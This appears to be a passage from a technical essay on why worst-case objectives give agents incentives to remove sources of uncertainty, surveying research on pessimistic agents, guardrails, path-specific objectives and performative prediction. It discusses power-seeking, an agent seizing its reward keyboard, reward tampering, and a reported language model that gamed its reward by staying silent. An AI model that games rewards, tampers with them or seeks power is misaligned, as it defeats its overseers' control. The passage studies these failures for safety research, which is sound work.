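Tarsney calls the agent with two good outcomes easy to please. It wants protection from the bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the good one. Nobody can predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is making it.

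The second kind of power leaves every outcome possible, including the worst. An agent that judges each option by its worst possible outcome, and has a single worst outcome, will therefore always choose to rule that outcome out, whatever its other goals. It wants the power to make outcomes impossible, and in this respect its behaviour is more predictable than that of the agents Tarsney considers.

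Tarsney finds the strongest general incentive where an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, meaning it could bring about any outcome with certainty or near certainty. Removing both sources from the regulator has this effect on a small scale, because an agent with free inputs and no disturbances can set the tank to any level with certainty. Tarsney expects the general argument to be much less predictive in a world with many strong competitors, where seeking power is risky and nobody can get much of it.

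A person can gain power without taking it from others. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all like mushrooms and green peppers, but who would each defer to anyone who suggested something else. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes rivalrous when people want different things and won't defer to one another. A worst-case planner in the group would include every topping a friend could possibly order in the uncertainty set, and would assume that someone will insist on the one the planner likes least.

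## When intervention adds uncertainty of its own

Removing a source can create new disturbances even when nobody retaliates. If the operator scraps the pump, for example, the disused pipe may leak or let water flow back out of the tank. Let $v$ be the largest push that such side effects could add in any period. If they add to the second source's pushes, the worst ten-period total after removal is

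$$25 + 10\,(3 + v) = 55 + 10v,$$

which is below the baseline of 80 only if $v$ is below 2.5.

The nested-set argument applies only if the set after the intervention lies inside the set before it. For the combined push, this holds up to $v = 5$, where the largest push is again 8. Between 2.5 and 5 the set still shrinks, but too little to justify a cost of 25. Above 5 the set grows, and the agent would refuse removal even if it were free. With $N$ periods the threshold is $5 - 25/N$, so a longer run raises it, to 4.75 for 100 periods, but it always stays below 5.

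The decision depends on the bound the agent can guarantee. If the side effects would actually push by at most 0.5 but the agent can't rule out 4, removal has a worst total of 95 and the agent keeps the pump. If the designer overlooks side effects, the model has $v = 0$, and the agent removes the pump however badly the pipe will leak. The road network had this form, since reducing the uncertainty of one road didn't change the ranges of the others.

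### An agent that assumes the worst about the unfamiliar

An agent may have no single reliable figure for $v$, only several models of what removal would do, all consistent with its observations so far. Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealized agent for this situation in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*.

A world model here is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far. The agent starts with a weight on every model in a list and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it takes the models with the largest weights until their combined weight exceeds a chosen share $\beta$. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02 and a $\beta$ of 0.95, it keeps the first three. Calling this set $M^\beta$, it then solves

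$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu \in M^\beta} V_\nu^\pi,$$

where $V_\nu^\pi$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. This is the distributionally robust objective from earlier, with reward in place of cost and the plausible models as the ambiguity set.

The list must contain the true environment. It can be long enough to include every model a computer could run, which makes the assumption mild but the agent impossible to build in practice. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives never fall below some positive number. Cohen and Hutter don't assume situations repeat or that the agent can recover from mistakes.

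Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent has a mentor, either a person or a policy that the designer already trusts. At each step the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their weights, and calculates how much reward the mentor would earn. The mentor chooses the action if this reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random positive margin, or if the worst-case estimate is zero.

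Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero, though they can't say how long either takes. The agent can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads earns twice as much, and the agent learns to pick heads more often.

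### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

Suppose nobody has ever scrapped a pump. The agent's list includes the true model and a copy that makes the same predictions until someone scraps a pump, then predicts zero reward forever, so no evidence before then can change the ratio of their weights. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in $M^\beta$, and scrapping the pump has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then does something else or, if every option has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.

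Let $w_E$ be the copy's initial weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of the agent itself ever causing the event for the first time is at most

$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

If the weight is one in a million, keeping this probability below 1 per cent requires a $\beta$ of 0.99999999. The designer doesn't have to list the bad events in advance, because the result applies to any event that a program can detect within set limits on time and memory.

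michaelcohen (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, a forum post with the same title as the paper, adds two qualifications. More complicated events need a higher $\beta$. The guarantee also concerns actions that cause an event immediately. An action that will probably cause it later counts as a separate event, which may be harder for a program to detect. The post concedes that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might not be very useful, and the researcher Rohin Shah makes the same point in a comment, saying that it might always defer to the mentor.

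A corollary in the paper states that, with high probability, causing an unprecedented event has no instrumental value for the pessimistic agent, because doing so makes the worst case as bad as possible. This is nearly the opposite of the result for the regulator, where removing a source of disturbance was useful because it improved the worst case.

Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about agents that might seize control of their own reward. Suppose operators enter the reward on a keyboard, and the agent considers two models plausible. In the first, the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are. In the second, it depends only on which keys someone presses, so the agent could do very well by taking over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models in its set expects a takeover to score badly, because it would displease the operators. Cohen and Hutter offer this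 argument as a motivation for pessimism and don't claim to have proved it.

### Why one rule recommends both removal and restraint

The worst-case rule favours removing the source when the agent is less certain about the source than about the effects of removing it, and leaving it alone when the opposite is true. The table below extends the regulator example. The agent may be unsure whether removing the pump has side effects of up to 6, and whether the pump, if left alone, will deteriorate until it can push by 12.

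| What the agent can't rule out | Worst total if it leaves the pump | Worst total if it removes the pump | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 80 | 55 | Remove |
| Side effects of removal | 80 | 115 | Leave |
| Deterioration of the pump | 150 | 55 | Remove |
| Both | 150 | 115 | Remove |

The earlier derivation of the incentive falls in the first row, because it gave the source a wide range and assumed the effect of removal was known exactly. Cohen and Hutter's agent is usually in the second row, because it has plenty of experience of ordinary operation but none of removal.

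The regulator guards against the worst outcome, while Cohen and Hutter's agent averages over outcomes within each model and guards against the worst model. Once long experience has brought all the plausible models into agreement about the pump, their agent values removal much as the expected-cost agent did. If the pump rarely pushes, their agent would refuse to pay 25 over ten periods even if removal had no side effects, whereas the regulator would pay. Some of their agent's restraint therefore comes from averaging, and a designer who added its caution about new actions to the regulator's objective would not get that part of the restraint.

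### How learning can weaken the restraint

Once the mentor has scrapped a pump, scrapping one is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing so. A more specific event, such as scrapping this particular pump, is still unprecedented, but it takes longer to describe, so ruling it out requires a higher $\beta$.

The agent could also learn from a reversible test. Suppose it can shut off the pump for the first period, free of charge, and measure the side effects, which then stay the same for the rest of the run. If the side effects could be as large as 6, the worst cost of the test period is 9 instead of 8. The adversary chooses 6, the agent turns the pump back on, and the total is 81. An agent that considers only the worst case therefore declines the test, even if the test is very likely to show that the side effects are small.

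The result changes if the agent can already rule out side effects above 4. Scrapping the pump immediately still has a worst total of 95, so the agent won't do that. But the test period now adds at most 7 to the total, which makes the worst total 79, so the agent runs the test. If the side effects turn out to be below about 2.2, it scraps the pump for the remaining nine periods. A safe test can lead the agent to make a removal it would have refused at the start.

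The more recent *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) allows some experimentation without a mentor. In its model, an agent faces a series of situations and either acts or abstains in each. Abstaining always earns zero. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the reward for acting can change only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. The agent acts only within a trusted region around the familiar case, and stops acting in any part of that region once evidence shows that acting there does harm.

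The radius of the trusted region is the natural logarithm of the number of decisions, or about 7 for a thousand decisions and 14 for a million. An agent with a longer run experiments further from what it knows because it has more time to make up for a bad result. Liaw and Plaut suggest that later versions could enlarge the region around places where acting has proved beneficial. Such an agent might work up in small steps to an intervention that was too unfamiliar to try directly.

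No method works if every situation is too unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent can't guarantee an average loss that approaches zero if every situation it encounters is at a distance equal to the length of its run. If it abstains, it may miss a gain every time, but if it acts even once, it may suffer a loss as large as all those gains combined.

A mentor helps with this problem. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent that must guess between two actions, knowing only that one leads to high reward forever and the other to low. Their agent can instead ask a mentor what to do and apply the answer in similar situations. They prove that both its average shortfall from the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks for help go to zero as the run gets longer, even when mistakes are permanent.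 But the agent is only as restrained as its mentor, so if operators routinely scrap pumps when a tank becomes erratic, it will learn to do the same and will eventually stop asking first.

Learning doesn't always remove excessive caution, though. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gives it a probability of harm above a set limit. If the observations are independent draws from an unchanging process, the true theory eventually outweighs the others. Without that assumption, some simple theories might treat harmless actions as harmful no matter how much data arrives. The paper lists this as an open problem and suggests that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help.

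The guardrail was also tested in a simulated game with ten possible actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. When the guardrail used a wide set of theories, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. Explosions were frequent when it used a narrow set.

### When uncertainty loosens the restraint

Designers can also restrain an agent by penalizing it for departing from what a predictive model expects trusted people to do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that this can fail in the unfamiliar situations where caution matters most. An ideal Bayesian predictor can't be sure how people would behave there, so it gives some probability to simple behaviour that they would never engage in. The agent can then adopt that behaviour at a small penalty. More training data helps very slowly,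 because simple, unprecedented events keep occurring.

In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Despite the penalty, the model learned to stay silent much of the time, which led the student to stay silent too. An automated judge preferred the original model's conversations to those of a tightly restricted version in 85 per cent of comparisons, and to those of a less restricted version in 89 per cent. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can exploit simple but unlikely behaviour, but it doesn't test the whole theory, which concerns much more capable systems.

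Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic predictor instead. It assigns each action the lowest probability given by any plausible model of the trusted people. The agent may ask for help when no action is acceptable. If the true model is one of the plausible models, the penalty is at least as strict as one based on the people themselves. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this predictor.

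### When doing nothing is also dangerous

An agent that is cautious about new actions needs a safe alternative. The regulator with the hard limit of 7 has none, since leaving the pump alone already breaks the limit. If removal is the only other option, the regulator will accept side effects of up to 4 instead of 2.5. If the side effects could exceed 4, neither option would satisfy the limit.

Liaw and Plaut avoid this difficulty by assuming that abstaining always earns zero. In the game that Bengio and colleagues used, the episode ends if the guardrail blocks every action.

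Cohen and Hutter don't assume that inaction is safe. Leaving the pump in place for a thousandth day is also unprecedented, and the agent's list can include a model in which all reward stops on that day. With a high enough $\beta$, every action available that day has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent defers to the mentor. The agent can therefore hold back only if someone is available to make the decision. For example, a surgical robot that becomes unsure halfway through an operation can't safely stop, so it needs a surgeon ready to take over.

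## Objectives that do not reward removing the source

A designer can penalize the regulator for scrapping the pump, as the harm term $h(x)$ does, or change the objective so that a smaller disturbance set no longer improves the score. The second approach requires finding the routes by which a decision affects the score. Researchers on agent incentives draw diagrams to find these routes.

### Paths from the decision to the score

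A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as a network of nodes and arrows. Some nodes are decisions, some are utilities (the scores the agent maximizes), and the rest are other features of the world. An arrow means that one node directly affects another.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to identify control incentives, which it calls instrumental control incentives. The test is whether the agent's best decision would score differently if one variable $X$ had the value that another decision would have given it, while everything else stayed the same. If this holds for every best decision, the agent has a control incentive on $X$. Suppose the regulator can only keep the pump or remove it for 25. Removal is best, with a worst-case ten-period total of 55. If the regulator paid the 25 but the pump's range stayed at 5, the total would be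 105, so the regulator has a control incentive on the pump's range.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on $X$ if and only if it contains a directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing forwards) from the decision through $X$ to a utility. Their theorem concerns expected utility, but it also covers the regulator if the utility is minus the worst-case total, which depends only on the decision and the sources' ranges. With a fixed set $W$, the arrows are

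$$\text{decision} \to \text{worst total} \leftarrow \text{pump's range}.$$

The agent would benefit from a smaller range, since the worst total would fall from 80 to 30 if the range were zero. Everitt and colleagues call this value of control. But no arrow leads from the decision to the range, so there is no control incentive. Replacing $W$ with $U(x)$ adds that arrow and completes the path:

$$\text{decision} \to \text{pump's range} \to \text{worst total}.$$

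A path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it. For example, if only one source can act at a time, a path also runs through the second source's range, but removing that source alone leaves the worst total at 50. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the diagrams don't show how strong an incentive is, and that the designer must already know which variables affect which.

Payments for tolerated disturbance and minimax regret, discussed earlier, leave this path in place and change only what the agent gains along it.

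### Scoring every action against the baseline set

The simplest way to cut the path is to score every action against the baseline set $W_0$, which would hold if the agent did nothing to change it:

$$\min_x\;\Big[\,c(x) + \max_{w \in W_0} f(x,w)\,\Big].$$

The pump's range now counts as 5 whatever the agent does. Removal adds 25 to the score without reducing any other part of it, so it scores 105. The agent prefers to do nothing, which scores 80.

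Everitt and colleagues suggest a similar change for a system that recommends posts. If the system earns a reward for each click, it can benefit from making users' opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. The designers can instead reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from users' original opinions. The system then earns no reward for changing those opinions but can still earn it by choosing posts that users already like.

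Baseline scoring also discourages harmless measures. The buffer vessel lowers the true worst total from 80 to 65 without touching the pump, but the baseline set still contains every push that would have reached the tank if the buffer weren't there. The buffer therefore scores 15 + 80 = 95, and the agent doesn't install it.

Another problem is that the score ignores any disturbance the agent adds. Suppose the operator can save 5 by no longer servicing the pump, whose range then widens from 5 to 9. Stopping the servicing scores 80 − 5 = 75, so the agent does it, although the true worst total is 120 − 5 = 115. The designer can fix this by scoring each action against every disturbance in either $W_0$ or $U(x)$. Stopping the servicing then scores 115, while removal still scores 105 and doing nothing still scores 80. This score never understates the worst case, because it includes everything in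 $U(x)$.

Neither version works well with a hard limit. If the deviation must stay within 7, the baseline push of 8 breaks the limit in every calculation, even for measures that would keep the deviation within 7 in practice. Every action then gets an infinitely bad score, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

### Cutting only the path through the source

The buffer can earn credit if the designer holds fixed what the pump does, instead of what reaches the tank. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) develop a general method of this kind in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the world into a part the agent may use as a means to its goal and a "delicate" part it may not. A delicate variable is hard to write a good reward for and easy to harm on purpose. A person's political beliefs are an example, since a designer might not want a machine to promote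 even the "right" beliefs.

To calculate the score, the designer first picks a default action, such as leaving everything alone, and works out how the delicate variable $Z$ would develop after it. Each candidate action $a$ then receives the score it would earn if $Z$ developed in that way, while everything else responded to $a$ as usual. If $\bar a$ is the default action, the score is

$$\mathcal{U}\big(a,\; Z_{\bar a}\big).$$

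In the diagram, this removes every directed path from the agent's action to $Z$, so the theorem rules out a control incentive on $Z$.

For the regulator, $Z$ is the pump's range. The table below compares the two methods over ten periods, using the earlier measures and costs.

| Measure | True worst total | Score against the baseline set | Score with the path through the pump cut |
|---|---|---|---|
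| Do nothing | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Avoid: connect the tank to another pipe | 60 | 110 | 60 |
| Shield: put a buffer vessel in between | 65 | 95 | 65 |
| Restrict: fit a governor to the pump | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Remove: scrap the pump | 55 | 105 | 105 |

With the path cut, the agent connects the tank to another pipe. Leaving the pump alone costs 10 more than fitting the governor. In runs of 13 periods or more, where scrapping would otherwise be best, it costs only 5 more. Without another pipe, the agent would use the buffer, and the extra cost over scrapping would grow by 2 per period.

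The cut also distinguishes the gauge from the damper, which looked identical in the original problem. The gauge keeps its full value because it only measures the pump's disturbances, while the damper has no value because it works by changing the pump.

Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to estimate how the delicate variable would develop:

- Simulate what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge.
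- Use a rule for how the variable usually changes.
- Assume that it stays as it is now.

The last option is closest to baseline scoring, but at each decision it uses the variable's current value instead of its starting value. If the pump breaks down by itself in period 4, the agent takes this into account from then on.

In one small example from the paper, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 and the short way earns 10, but a person is blocking the short way, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent that scores its actions as if the person will stay on the path takes the long way. If the person ends up in the river anyway, the second agent takes the short way, because it can now do so without pushing anyone.

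The method ensures only that the agent gains nothing by influencing the delicate variable, so the agent may still affect it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the variable to be stable, meaning that actions which don't aim to change it are unlikely to harm it. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box that opens under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. The pump may not be stable in this sense. If connecting the tank to another pipe leaves the pump working against a closed valve, the pump could burn out. The score would not reflect that damage, or the wider range that results from stopping the servicing.

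Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty by giving good recommendations. All three estimates slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 per cent to training time. But removing the incentive did not stop the drift, because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Their preferences drifted even when the system recommended articles at random.

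Outside a simulation, the default outcome is also hard to estimate. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't separate the effect that passes through the delicate variable from other effects, so the designer must make further assumptions.

### Decisions that are stable and decisions that are optimal

A designer can avoid simulating a default by using the uncertainty set that the agent's own decision produced. This idea comes from performative prediction, the study of predictions that change what they predict. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant may not repay a loan and charges a high interest rate, the rate makes the applicant less likely to repay.

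*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two kinds of solution. A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that results from its use. It is performatively optimal if no other model, used in its place, would have a lower loss on the data that would then result. Only performative optimality rewards a model for changing the data in ways that lower its loss.

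In one example, a coin's bias shifts towards the model's prediction. The chance of heads is $0.7 + 0.2\,\theta$ when the model predicts a chance of $0.5 + \theta$, and the loss is the squared error. The stable model predicts 75 per cent, which is correct, and has an average loss of 0.1875. The optimal model predicts 83 per cent, although the true chance is then only 77 per cent. Its average loss is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated prediction makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. This trades some accuracy for less randomness, much as the regulator incurs a penalty to shrink its disturbance set.

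The same distinction works for worst-case objectives. Let

$$J(x \mid x') = c(x) + \max_{w \in U(x')} f(x,w)$$

be the score of decision $x$ against the set that decision $x'$ produces. A decision $x^*$ is stable if it minimizes $J(x \mid x^*)$ and optimal if it minimizes $J(x \mid x)$. For the regulator, with only two options, the scores are as follows.

| Decision | Against the set after keeping the pump | Against the set after removing it |
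|---|---|---|
| Keep the pump | 80 | 30 |
| Remove the pump | 105 | 55 |

Removing the pump is optimal because it scores 55, which is lower than the 80 for keeping it. But removal is not stable, because against the smaller set that results, the agent would do better to keep the pump. Keeping the pump is stable, because removal would score 105 against the larger set that the agent then faces.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) calls these two ways of improving a score "learning" and "steering". An agent learns by doing well under current conditions and steers by changing those conditions to suit itself. *Performative Power* (2022) links steering to a firm's power over the people whose data it uses. An agent that seeks only stability learns but doesn't try to steer.

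The agent can still steer by accident, and in a harmful direction. While the operator services the pump, stopping would score 75 instead of 80, so servicing is not stable. Once the operator has stopped and the range is 9, resuming would score 120 instead of 115, so the agent doesn't resume. Stopping is therefore the only stable decision, and its true worst total is 115, although continued servicing would keep that total at 80. Unlike an agent using baseline scoring, this agent prepares for the wider range, but it doesn't account for the effect of its own decision on that range. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing the agent observes there challenges its choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) notes that stable solutions can be far from optimal and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. Those methods bring back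 the incentive to remove the source, which is a problem for a designer who wants to protect it.

Stability also offers little protection after a permanent removal. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the basic framework, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first. A decision to keep the pump would therefore bring it back, whereas a real pump stays scrapped. If someone removes it by mistake, the agent faces only the second source, doing nothing becomes stable, and the objective gives no reason to replace the pump.

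### Robust versions of performative prediction

The usual way to find a stable model is to retrain repeatedly on the data the previous model produced. *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this with a worst-case objective. In each round, the method chooses the best decision against the ambiguity set from the previous round, so the objective never rewards a decision for shrinking its own set.

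Their convergence condition depends on four quantities. Let $\epsilon$ measure how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the decision, and $\beta$ how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and $\rho$ the extra curvature that guarding against the worst distribution adds. Retraining converges to a single stable decision if

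$$\epsilon < \frac{\gamma + \rho}{\beta}.$$

Without the robust objective, $\rho$ is zero and the condition is stricter. If the loss also changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, the stable decision's worst-case loss exceeds the optimal one's by at most $2\epsilon^2L^2/(\gamma+\rho)$. Halving the agent's influence on the data cuts this bound to a quarter. Giving up steering adds little to the worst-case loss when the agent has little influence, which is also when a source needs the least protection. The result requires decisions on a continuous scale, so it doesn't cover scrapping a pump.

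In a simulated credit-scoring test, Jia and colleagues trained models on 200 borrowers who could change some of their data to look safer. The robust method had little advantage when borrowers could change their data only slightly, but it consistently did better on new data when they could change more. If they could change their data too much, retraining failed to converge.

Some robust methods look for the performative optimum instead. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) proposes a method that protects against errors in the designer's model of how people will react. The agent still gains from steering people, and the protection makes that steering more reliable.

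Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, seek stable decisions and let the size of the ambiguity set vary with the decision. Their original definition of stability holds both the centre and the size of the set fixed while the agent compares decisions. To make the problem solvable, they replace the size limit with a penalty $\lambda(\theta)$ on distributions far from the observed data, where a larger penalty corresponds to a smaller set. They prove that their methods converge to a stable decision under suitable conditions. The observed data still stay fixed during each comparison, but $\lambda$ varies with the decision, so the agent can improve its score by choosing a decision with a larger penalty. A designer who wants to remove this incentive would also have to hold $\lambda$ fixed.

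### Penalties for impact and irreversibility

A penalty leaves the path in place and works only if it outweighs what the agent gains along it. In the ice-cream example, barging raises the reward from 1 to 10, so any penalty above 9 prevents it. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11 for comparison, but that would not be enough if the ice cream were worth 20. The designer must therefore know how much the agent could gain, including in situations that haven't arisen yet.

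The designer could add a penalty of $\kappa$ for each unit by which the pump's range departs from 5 in either direction. If changing the range carries no other penalty, each unit of reduction improves the objective by 10 over ten periods, so a one-off penalty above 10 per unit keeps the range at 5. As with the harm term, a longer run needs a larger one-off penalty, but a penalty above 1 per unit in every period works for a run of any length. Unlike a reward for tolerated disturbance, the penalty never encourages the agent to widen the range.

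A charge on changes to the range can encourage the agent to prevent changes that other people want. Suppose the source is the neighbour from earlier, who decides to disconnect from the tank. The range then falls to zero, and with a one-off charge of 12 per unit, the agent's total becomes 30 + 60 = 90, compared with 80 if the neighbour stays. The agent therefore benefits from stopping the neighbour from leaving if doing so adds less than 10 to its total. To avoid this, the designer can charge only for departures from what would have happened without the agent, but then has to predict what the neighbour would have done.

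Farquhar and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with methods that discourage an agent from changing parts of its environment for any reason. Such a general penalty can protect an unstable source from accidents, which a path-specific objective can't do, but it also discourages harmless side effects.

A designer could set the irreversibility penalty equal to the cost of undoing the action. If a replacement pump costs 40, the total cost of scrapping the old one is 65. When there is no other pipe, the agent then prefers the governor to scrapping in runs of up to 32 periods, instead of 12. This is a reasonable way to set the penalty for scrapping a pump, but a person's death cannot be undone. When an action would cause irreversible harm of this kind, the designer would do better to exclude it, which requires a way to recognize every action that has the same result.

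### Whether invariance removes the incentive

*The Hammer and the Nuke*, a blog post, proposes a different remedy for AI systems that might tamper with their own rewards. A computer has to store the reward somewhere, so an agent may be able to change the stored number instead of doing the task. The post writes the agent's observed reward as $R + \nu$, where $R$ is the intended reward and $\nu$ is the change caused by tampering. Ordinary robust methods prepare for the worst $\nu$ in a fixed set, whereas an agent that tampers looks for the best $\nu$ in a set that depends on its own policy.

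The post argues that worst-case robustness doesn't prevent tampering, because a guarantee against bad values of $\nu$ gives the agent no reason to refuse good ones. This is correct, and the pump example shows it even more clearly, because there the worst-case objective itself gives the agent a reason to interfere.

The proposed solution is to make the policy invariant, so that the agent acts the same way whatever state the reward hardware is in. According to the post, tampering then doesn't change the agent's behaviour and so has no instrumental value. This doesn't follow, because an agent with an invariant policy can still overwrite its reward in the first period, without checking the hardware, and collect the higher reward. Likewise, a regulator that always scraps the pump at the start, without looking at it, lowers its worst total from 80 to 55.

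Everitt and colleagues distinguish response incentives from control incentives. An agent has a response incentive if its best decisions must react to a variable, which requires a path from the variable to the decision. A control incentive requires a path from the decision through the variable to the score. An invariant policy blocks only the first path, so the designer has to make the score invariant to remove the control incentive. The post mentions an existing method that does this, in which the agent judges possible futures by its current reward function. Farquhar and colleagues classify that method as a special case of their own.

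The post reports no experiments and lists several gaps. Nobody has a reliable way to decide which physical states count as the reward hardware, and the model does not cover an agent that rewrites its own policy or builds a successor.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | What the designer must know | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline-set scoring | The set that would hold without the agent's intervention | Harmless shielding earns nothing, and added disturbance goes uncounted |
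| Path-specific objective | Which variable to protect, what affects it and how it would develop by default | The agent can damage an unstable source by accident |
| Performative stability | The set that the current decision produces | The agent can cause harm without recognizing its own part in it, and has no reason to reverse a permanent removal |
| Impact penalty | What the agent could gain, over what period and with what alternatives | The gain may exceed the penalty, and the agent may block changes that others want |
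| Invariant policy | Which states belong to the protected source | The agent can interfere without observing the source |

Of these remedies, stability requires the least knowledge. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a designer can check whether a model is stable using only the data it produces, but must compare it with every alternative to check whether it is optimal. A path-specific objective requires much more knowledge, but it is the only remedy that lets the regulator choose another pipe or a buffer on its merits while giving no credit for changes to the pump.

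It also requires the designer to decide what deserves protection, which Farquhar and colleagues describe as a complicated ethical choice. The bound $|w_1| \le 5$ is the same whether the disturbance comes from a pump or a neighbour, so the designer has to specify which of them the agent may not use as a means to its goal.
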